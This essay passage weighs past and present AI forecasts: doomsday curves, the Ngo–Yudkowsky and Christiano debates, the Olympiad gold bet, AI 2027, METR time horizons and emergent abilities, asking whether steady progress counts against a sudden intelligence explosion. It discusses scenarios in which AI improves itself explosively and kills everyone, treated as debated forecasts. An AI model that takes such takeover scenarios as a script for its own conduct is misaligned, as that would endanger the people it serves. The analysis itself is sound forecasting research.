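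Some readers think it unfair to call this a failed forecast. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the date was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster wanted people to control population growth before finite resources limited it. The paper's subtitle is also conditional, since it says population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" in the past.

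Strictly, then, nothing has refuted the headline claim, because its condition didn't hold. But a forecast that depends on such a condition is only arithmetic, as is "AI will be superintelligent by 2030 if current trends continue". Only the suggestion that the trend would continue could have been wrong. The 1960 paper was more serious about that suggestion. It stated "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and said that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years.

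Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and observes that prominent warnings today rarely include dates and are instead framed in terms of risk and probability. Forecasts about AI's abilities are a partial exception because many have dates. Forecasts that include probabilities are often easier to score.

### Dates for thinking machines

In 1965, Good wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

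Good's date passed without the machine he predicted. That doesn't refute his forecast, since "more probable than not" is compatible with a 49% chance of failure, but it doesn't count in his favor either. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, when the best chatbots were well short of general superhuman intelligence. His wider window is still open. If some current forecasts are correct, he will have identified it 37 years in advance, though with only one event to predict, that could be insight or luck.

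In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from around 1950, to see whether such dates carry any information. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or amateurs, and whether they had already failed or were still open.

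If people say "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, at least two of the three predictions must be wrong. The figure probably reflects something about people, such as the length of a career, more than what they know about machines. This pattern is a good reason to ignore a date from someone who doesn't explain how they reached it.

Even a careful forecaster could say for decades that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Suppose it depended on one rare insight with a 5% chance of turning up in any year. The expected wait would be twenty years in 1960 and, if the insight still hadn't turned up, twenty years in 2000. But the forecaster should become less sure of the 5% as the decades pass, because at that rate the chance of forty years without success is only 13%.

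Public predictions may also be a biased sample, because people who think human-level AI is two centuries away seldom write articles to say so. Polls avoid some of this problem by asking people who might otherwise have stayed silent. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie took around 1972. When asked how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at the level of an adult human, 1% chose ten years, 17% twenty, 19% fifty, and 25% more than fifty. The answers did not cluster at twenty years. The people who chose twenty were wrong, and strictly the people who chose fifty were wrong too.

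In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 replied. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the most cited AI researchers, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050. No such machine existed by the end of 2022, which was 90% likely according to the median forecast. The later dates have not yet arrived.

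The same survey also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and the answers are now easier to judge. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers train on enormous datasets with very fast hardware. Most respondents therefore didn't expect the route that has brought AI closest to their definition, so if their dates prove accurate, it won't be because they understood how the work would go.

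### Ngo asks for predictions

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky, who expected a catastrophic intelligence explosion, for forecasts that people could check before it happened. They talked in writing over several sessions and later published the transcripts.

In one session, Ngo and Yudkowsky revisit Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky argued that AI could improve quickly by rewriting itself. Developers first made neural networks much better by a cruder method, giving them far more computing power. Yudkowsky admits that he concentrated on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and overlooked "a more boring way".

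Yudkowsky doesn't think the surprise counts against recursive self-improvement itself. He says he had always presented it as how AI would go far beyond the human level, not how it would get there. Ngo replies that someone who learned in 2008 that some unknown kind of AI revolution was coming should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to the subject. The argument also needed a premise that nobody had stated, that nothing else would come along and matter more. Yudkowsky agrees that people should state such premises explicitly.

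Both have a point. Training bigger networks doesn't refute claim 3, which is about what happens after AI can do the research. But the theory didn't predict the field's most important development in decades, so that development isn't evidence for the theory either.

Yudkowsky's expectations rest heavily on expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. Ngo then asks which successful new predictions people have made with the theory. Yudkowsky answers that people seldom make any, because the theory is so simple that common sense has usually led them to the same conclusions already. He compares it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people enjoy sex. This does follow from the theory, but nobody finds it impressive because everyone already knew it.

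Ngo worries that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and he considers advance prediction almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky says natural selection and human beings are the only two examples of general intelligence being created or at work, so a theory about it has to rely on facts already known. He compares himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who still has to guess which way is north but should walk with less confidence than someone with a map.

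Being lost in a forest is a fair comparison for the problem, and refusing to guess would not help. But the comparison is harder to reconcile with his confidence about the outcome. When asked, he put the chance that an unexpected "miracle" would save humanity from AI at less than 10%, partly because he thought people were unprepared to use a miracle if one came.

In a later session, Ngo asks Yudkowsky whether he made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky can't think of any, and says his model isn't supposed to produce such predictions, apart from "a rare flash of predictability". He gives Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, some credit for predicting something like GPT-3.

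Much of the session is about the difference between "shallow" thought, roughly the large-scale pattern-matching of systems like GPT-3, and the "deep" thought that Yudkowsky believes science needs. The two sessions contain a few statements specific enough to check against events.

| Statement in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ngo: mathematics is like Go, so AI can do it by shallow methods. | AI does advanced mathematics. Whether its methods are shallow is unclear. |
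| Yudkowsky: GPT-4 won't write sound, correct science papers. | Right |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-5, if it is GPT-3 with more layers and training, largely won't either. | Hard to score, because GPT-5 also had extensive training in step-by-step reasoning |
| Yudkowsky: it would be a great surprise if people got such papers out of shallow methods within five years. | Wrong if mathematics counts as science and the methods count as shallow |
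| Yudkowsky: he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with humanlike conversation. | Happened by 2025 |
| Yudkowsky: AI will kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercial. | Wrong: the company Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities |

Before publication, Yudkowsky softened the last statement to something he would "very tentatively guess". He had also hedged the statement about papers within five years, saying he couldn't rule it out.

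Ngo's remark about mathematics has held up well. He called it an advance prediction when machines had mastered Go but not mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of famous open problems. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him, so the result is only weak evidence for one view over the other. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, and said he would be astonished if it turned out to be harder for AI than inventing nanotechnology. Both expected that mathematics would need new techniques, and it did.

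The remaining statements are hard to test because they depend on the word "shallow". Yudkowsky said that if an AI wrote good science papers, he would next ask whether it had learned so many shallow things that they added up to something deep. That may be a sensible question, but without a way to measure depth, either answer fits any result. He was aware of the difficulty. He said that when AI does something earlier than expected, part of the surprise should go towards "AI is advancing faster than I thought" and part towards "this task was easier than I thought", but he gave no rule for dividing it.

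Ngo ran into the same problem when he proposed other tests. He asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said that a model could do this by repeating points from the internet, without any ability to do science. Ngo also suggested papers that pass peer review, but Yudkowsky had little faith in reviewers and didn't think this would show much either. Ngo thought this position was reasonable, but said it made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

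Yudkowsky is stricter with other people's theories than with his own. If someone draws a graph in hindsight to show that progress in AI was continuous all along, he is unimpressed unless somebody used that graph at the time to predict the right abilities. This is a good rule, but his own account of why the rise of neural networks leaves his old argument intact also came after the fact.

He did make one clear commitment that is still open. He doesn't think people can get an AI to work out how to make two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells, and put them on a plate, without the world ending. If an AI did this and the world didn't end, he would be wrong. Nobody is likely to run the test soon, and nobody would survive to record a result that proved him right.

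### A gold medal by 2025

Late in 2021, Yudkowsky gave a much better forecast because Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, insisted on a number. They discussed whether an AI would perform at gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano settled on a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano published both figures in February 2022 and wrote that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner and consider a sudden takeoff more likely.

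The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group a similar question in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts in the relevant fields gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They solved five of the six problems and failed on the last.

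Everyone had thought the medal unlikely, so nobody can claim to have predicted it, but their probabilities can still be compared. Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Christiano 8%, so the medal doubles the odds of the view behind Yudkowsky's forecast relative to the view behind Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. His probability was also about seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%. If there had been no medal, the odds would have moved only slightly towards Christiano, because 84% divided by 92% is about 0.91.

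A factor of two is useful, but it comes from one event that is only loosely connected to superintelligence. A person might have expected the medal because they knew a lot about competition mathematics. The result was also less abrupt than the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 make it look. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system had already reached silver standard, one point short of gold, though it took far longer on some problems than the rules allow human contestants. By the spring of 2025, a gold medal was no longer unlikely.

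The tournament's organisers later found little relation between participants' accuracy on questions like this one and their estimates of the risk of human extinction. So although the medal is evidence that superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, we can't use it to decide which group's views about the next seventy-five years to trust.

### Deadlines for sceptics

The 2.3% forecast was sceptical, and it was a bad one. Earlier sceptics also named events. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without being generally intelligent.

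Other sceptical forecasts are as hard to check as forecasts with no date. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 41% of those who answered said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. The first answer can't be confirmed before 2056, though a machine could prove it wrong sooner, and the second can never be confirmed. "Never" is a bolder forecast than "in twenty years", though people seldom mock it in the same way.

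In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would fail at least three of five tasks through 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, follow a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. AI now looks most likely to succeed at the last task, since it has already produced computer-checked proofs of very difficult theorems, and least likely to succeed at cooking. Words like "competently" leave room for argument, but Marcus named the tasks, the number and the year in advance, which most people on either side have not done.

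### "AI 2027"

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was far more specific than anything Good or Vinge wrote. In the scenario, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027 and speeds up research so much that superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Not every author's median estimate was 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave 2028 as his median when the scenario came out, so the later date isn't an after-the-fact excuse.

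The authors also published the model behind the dates. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized it in detail. One of his main complaints was that the forecast hardly depended on its input data. The model started from METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

This makes the starting point almost irrelevant, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total. The first *n* doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

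| Doublings still needed | Time if each doubling is 10% faster | Time if every doubling takes five months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 months | 50 months |
| 30 | 48 months | 150 months |

Starting with an AI whose time horizon is a million times shorter adds twenty doublings to the forecast. This delays the result by 15 months if each doubling takes less time than the last, but by more than eight years if every doubling takes equally long. Assuming the accelerating curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, whatever current AI can do.

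This curve resembles von Foerster's but accelerates more slowly. Each of his doublings took half as long as the last, while each doubling here takes nine-tenths as long, but both curves reach infinity on a fixed date. Von Foerster had two thousand years of estimates that followed his curve. The time horizon's record covered only about six years in 2025, and titotal argued that this was much too short to distinguish the curve from others that fitted equally well.

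Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued mainly that an AI able to do everything a human can do has an effectively infinite time horizon, because there is no limit on the length of task it can manage. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so he concluded that the horizon's growth must speed up at some point.

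The argument is sound if such an AI is coming, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. The bend could begin at a horizon of one day or of ten years. The date in the forecast depends on which horizon is chosen, and the data in 2025 couldn't settle that choice. Using judgement was reasonable, provided that readers didn't mistake the result for a measurement.

Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were about on schedule. If progress continued at that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around the spring of 2029. The group had already moved its dates before this review. Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030" in November 2025, and a rebuilt model the following month put full automation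 of coding several years later than the original model had.

Forecast dates have since moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The authors' main reason is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

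### Learning or evasion

A critic could say that the group predicted 2027, retreated when the evidence went against it and came back when the mood changed, while a supporter could say that the authors changed their minds when the facts changed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Boudry follows on the patching of theories, offers a way to choose between these descriptions.

Lakatos used the term "hard core" for the ideas in a research programme that its scientists won't give up. He called a programme progressive if the changes they make around that core lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain what has already happened.

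His subject was mostly physics, and astronomy provides two cases. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury was straying too, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

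Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times, and both proposals were respectable because he told people where to look. Only the search showed which one was right. When a forecaster gives an honest reason for a new date, that reason must also imply something else that people can check, and someone then has to check it.

By this standard, the early forecasters did poorly. Those who replaced one distant date with another usually predicted nothing in between. Yudkowsky's adjustment to the neural network revolution also looks degenerating. He kept the hard core, the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will improve itself explosively, and changed his account of how AI gets there only after the event. The people who predicted that larger networks would keep improving had the progressive programme in those years.

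Johansen and Sornette later fitted the growth of both population and economic output to curves that become infinite around 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked. They took the date to mark an abrupt change to a new regime, and the peak as a sign that the change had begun. This could improve on von Foerster's forecast if they said what the new regime would look like. If any slowdown counts as its start, their date is less likely to be proved wrong than his because it claims much less.

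AI Futures Project has a better but mixed record on this test. It made predictions for particular years, published its misses and explained its revisions. It has also moved its dates both earlier and later. A forecaster who only wanted to avoid refutation would have no motive to bring a date forward, because the forecast could then be proved wrong sooner. However, the group's first model was so insensitive to its starting data that good or bad news about current AI should barely have changed its forecast. When a date moves by years although the published model would hardly have moved it, the change comes from the forecasters' judgement, which outsiders can't inspect.

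Lakatos set no limit on how long a research programme may degenerate before its supporters should abandon it. He thought it could be rational to stay with a losing programme, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing, because programmes sometimes recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. This is a serious objection for the history of physics, but forecasters can avoid it by saying in advance how much a missed forecast will count against their view.

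The November update makes this possible because it contains probabilities. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would not beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the start of 2028. A sceptic who had put the chance of such AI at 5% would have given that outcome 95%. If 2028 begins without such AI, the likelihood ratio will be between about 0.4 and 0.7, so a reader who had thought the two views equally credible should give the update's view a probability between 27% and 41%, whatever new date the forecasters choose. If the AI does arrive in time, the ratio will be between 7 and 13 in the update's favour.

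## Would steady public progress count against a sudden jump?

We can start testing claim 4, that the rise to superintelligence will be sudden, before 2028 because developers and testers have published AI's scores for years. Paul Christiano, who gave the Olympiad gold medal an 8% chance, thinks a steady climb in such measures makes a sudden rise less likely. Yudkowsky thinks a steady climb is almost no evidence either way. They debated this in writing in autumn 2021.

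### Why progress might be gradual

Christiano's case starts from an observation about inventions, which Astral Codex Ten describes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Anyone who can build a cool thing today could probably have built a slightly less cool version a little earlier, which would still have been pretty cool. An AI that does nine-tenths of a researcher's job should therefore appear, and make money, before one that does the whole job.

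Christiano also argues from competition. When something is obviously valuable, many people try to build it in many ways, and they use up the improvements within reach. A large jump requires all of them to have missed something big, which happens more easily in neglected fields. Christiano says AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, was such a case, because few people had worked seriously on Go programs before and there was a lot left to find.

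His best-known prediction concerns the world economy, whose output now doubles about every 25 years. He expects output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. The two men disagree sharply about the last years before superintelligence, but their predictions can't yet be tested against each other because neither kind of doubling has happened.

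### Jumps in older technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the new record comes 95 years early.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twelve of them, or 32%, contained at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and equaled a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced all of these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is more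 like an upper bound than an average. Neither of the AI trends they checked, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around the neural network AlexNet in 2012, contained a jump of even ten years.

The probability this implies for AI depends on whether one counts by years or by records. The trends averaged about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which gives a single trend a 1% chance of one in a decade. Counted by records, 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so fifty new AI models would have about a 50% chance of producing one. Neither figure applies well to AI, because many of the years come from ancient times, when little was changing, and many of the records came years apart, which left more time for a large improvement between them.

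Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is also a problem when progress is fast. METR's time horizon has lately been doubling about every 4.3 months. Ten years at that rate is 28 doublings, an increase of about 250 million times. To count as even a ten-year jump, a new model would have to go from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of about two million working years. A far smaller leap could still be sudden in any sense that matters, so the absence of ten-year jumps from a trend this fast is no reason for comfort.

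The historical cases are more useful for showing how jumps happen. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aeroplanes had steadily improved in speed and range. The Wright brothers' first plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. When planes had the range to cross the Atlantic in 1919, the transatlantic speed record rose about fourfold at once because planes had been getting faster for sixteen years. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. Grace notes that someone who had watched rocket speeds rise faster than plane speeds could have predicted the missile jump.

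This supports part of each man's view. Gradual changes in the parts led to a sudden change in what people could do, as Christiano would expect, but anyone who watched only the transatlantic record would have had no warning.

### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky thinks progress in bridges and ships is irrelevant, because whether some undiscovered algorithm would make AI vastly better depends on facts about algorithms, not on how smoothly shipbuilding progressed. He grants that every invention has predecessors, but denies that they must have had a proportional share of its effects. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans, but they don't get 10% of the way to the Moon.

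His favourite physical example is a nuclear pile. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes this from the better-known jump in explosives, where the best bomb went from less than twice the power of TNT in 1940 to 4,500 times in 1945. The AI analogy concerns a single pile that goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as people add fuel. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more, but runs away if that number rises slightly above one. The same arithmetic applies to Good's rounds of self-improvement.

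*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that METR's time horizon has roughly followed an exponential curve, but warns that a smooth input can have an abrupt result. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, and that was enough for a huge difference in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares think another threefold or fourfold increase in model size might have a similar effect, or that it might instead take a new design and a decade of research.

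Christiano's supporters reply that the Wright brothers' first flight supports their side. It covered a short distance and changed almost nothing, and aircraft transformed travel only after decades of investment. On their view, AI has already passed the equivalent of that first flight and is now in the long period of improvement. They also think evolution is a poor guide, because it didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers measure usefulness and work to increase it.

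Christiano has the better argument about economic impact, since new products usually start out bad. But his reply assumes that the first system past a threshold would also be bad. That depends on whether AI research has a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile, and we can't tell that from the history of early aeroplanes.

### How far steady progress should move a reader

Steady progress counts against claim 4 only if the claim made such progress less likely. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if people can fit a trend to a benchmark, he expects the trend to continue, at least the next time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who also took part in the debate, suggested that he and Christiano choose a set of performance measures and bet on how many would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms, because they would both estimate the odds from the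 same past data. Ordinary benchmark scores are only weak evidence against the view of someone who expects them until a sudden jump.

Other people who expect a sudden rise think AI advances through rare insights that each produce a leap, so they should expect some leaps before the last one. The table gives invented figures for a reader who is undecided between a gradual and a sudden rise, and who splits the probability of a sudden rise equally between many leaps and one final threshold. A steady year is one in which the main measures stay close to their trends.

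| View | Chance of a steady year | Probability at the start | After four steady years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 95% | 50% | 57% |
| Sudden rise, with many leaps on the way | 80% | 25% | 14% |
| Sudden rise at one final threshold | 95% | 25% | 29% |

Claim 4 as a whole falls only from 50% to 43%, but belief shifts more within it, from the many-leaps version, which makes predictions, to the final-threshold version, which doesn't. The odds of a final threshold against the gradual view are still 1 to 2, but it now makes up two-thirds of claim 4's remaining probability. A believer who began by expecting many leaps should notice if their belief has shifted to a final threshold in this way.

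A threshold claim is much easier to test if its defender says where the threshold is. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. GPT-4, from 2023, had 1.8 trillion, according to an unofficial estimate repeated on the book's website. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or five to six successive steps, each proportionally as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models became far more useful, but none of the steps set off an intelligence explosion. This is good evidence against the idea that any step of that size is enough to cause one, but poor evidence about whether the next step will.

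### The time horizon

METR has the longest public record for general-purpose models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI six times on each task and fits a curve for the AI's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

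The horizon used to double about every seven months, and it has grown faster since 2024. A reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, puts the recent doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, and probably between fivefold and ninefold. METR's own figure is similar, at four months according to Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update.

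The pace has increased, but this is not a jump. If the faster doubling began in January 2024, then by the end of 2026 the horizon would have grown as much as it would have in nearly five years at the old rate. That would put it almost two years ahead of the old trend, but the lead would have built up over three years and many models.

Individual readings are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old set. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress, so METR might not be able to tell if a new model jumped five months ahead of the trend. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had been timed with actual people, and the times for the rest were estimates. In May 2026, METR warned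 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Kinniment and colleagues have since added harder tasks, but the data are weakest at the top of the scale, where a jump would show up first.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The result is still reassuring for claim 4, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without bending it. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time could also be off.

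Steady growth in the time horizon also need not mean steady growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved only slightly could have seemed to make a large jump across the first range.

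Two other records show no jump either. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and finds that one curve fits the results well from June 2023 to February 2026. However, language models estimated how long the tasks would take humans. Naam reports that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

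The public record therefore fits a gradual rise. It doesn't show whether the curve is exponential or bends slowly upwards, since the two look alike at first, but the difference matters more for claim 3 than for claim 4.

### From almost nothing to almost everything

Scores on some benchmarks seem to have risen suddenly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. When it launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC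 Prize, which runs the test.

A score that runs from 0 to 100% exaggerates suddenness because it must flatten near both ends. When almost every problem is too hard, an AI can improve a great deal and still score near zero. Then many problems come within reach at about the same time, and the score rises quickly until few are left. Converting the score to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, removes some of this distortion. Epoch published Tier 4 scores between the two dates, so we can check how sudden the gain was.

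| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 0.05 |
| November 2025 | 19% | 0.23 |
| January 2026 | 31% | 0.45 |
| September 2026 (revised set) | 97.6% | 41 |

The odds doubled about every two months until January 2026, and then about every five weeks. Progress seems to have sped up, but most of the apparent leap from 31% to 97.6% is the steep middle of the curve. The speedup is uncertain because Epoch had changed the problem set by September, and because a single problem has a large effect on the odds when scores are near 100%.

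ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge. On the standard setup, the odds rose more than 200-fold in eight months, a doubling every month or faster. But "under 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.1%, so we can't tell how much the models improved before the score began to move. The same model also gained 30 points when the setup changed, so comparing a standard score one month with an adapted score the next would show a jump even if the models hadn't improved.

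There is also a selection effect. Test designers want problems that current models fail, so new benchmarks start near zero, and people lose interest in them once models score near 100%. Models will therefore go from failing to passing almost any famous benchmark during the short time it is in use. Neither of these two is good evidence for claim 4, but they do show that an AI score under 1% is a very weak reason to expect slow progress.

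### Smooth or sudden, depending on the measure

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem extends beyond percentages to every measure of AI ability. None has equal units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. If Lewis is right, nobody can tell from a chart whether a gain was large or small.

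The older technologies had the same problem. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, that was a jump of more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The choice of trend matters as much as the choice of measure. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships showed eleven jumps of at least ten years of progress if one expected exponential growth, and none if one expected the growth rate itself to rise.

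Researchers have debated whether language models improve suddenly, using the term "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, accuracy on some kinds of arithmetic stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply.

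Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness came from the scoring. Most of the examples used all-or-nothing measures, which give a sum with one wrong digit the same score as a nonsense answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

Suppose an AI must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step.

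| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises gently and the right column takes off, though they describe the same AI.

Schaeffer's explanation doesn't account for every apparent jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The dispute is now narrower but unresolved, because many apparent jumps disappear under a finer measure and some don't. It is also much easier to find a finer measure afterwards than to use it to predict when an ability will arrive.

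"Mirage" is also too strong a word for the jumps that do disappear under partial-credit scoring. People usually need the whole task done, and someone who employs an AI to run a ten-step experiment gets no usable result if only nine steps are correct. All-or-nothing scores are therefore often the right way to measure impact, although partial credit should be used to forecast it.

Models have designed evaluations for METR, but none was useful, so a count of successes stands at zero. Newsroom America reports, however, that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If a later model starts to produce useful designs, the count will jump from zero even though the ratings had already been improving.

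Yudkowsky raised a fair objection to this kind of reasoning when he and Christiano discussed Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and Christiano calculated that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched the past for a measure that made the leap look smaller. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. This is the right defence, because if people choose the measure and the trend line before the result, neither side can pick the version that suits it. Readers can then check how many months early the result came, which doesn't require a scale with even units.

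### Models that the public has not seen

All of this evidence comes from models that developers have released or publicly described, but a sudden jump in capability would begin inside a company. If the best internal model is far ahead of the best public one, steady public progress shows only that developers have released improvements at a steady pace.

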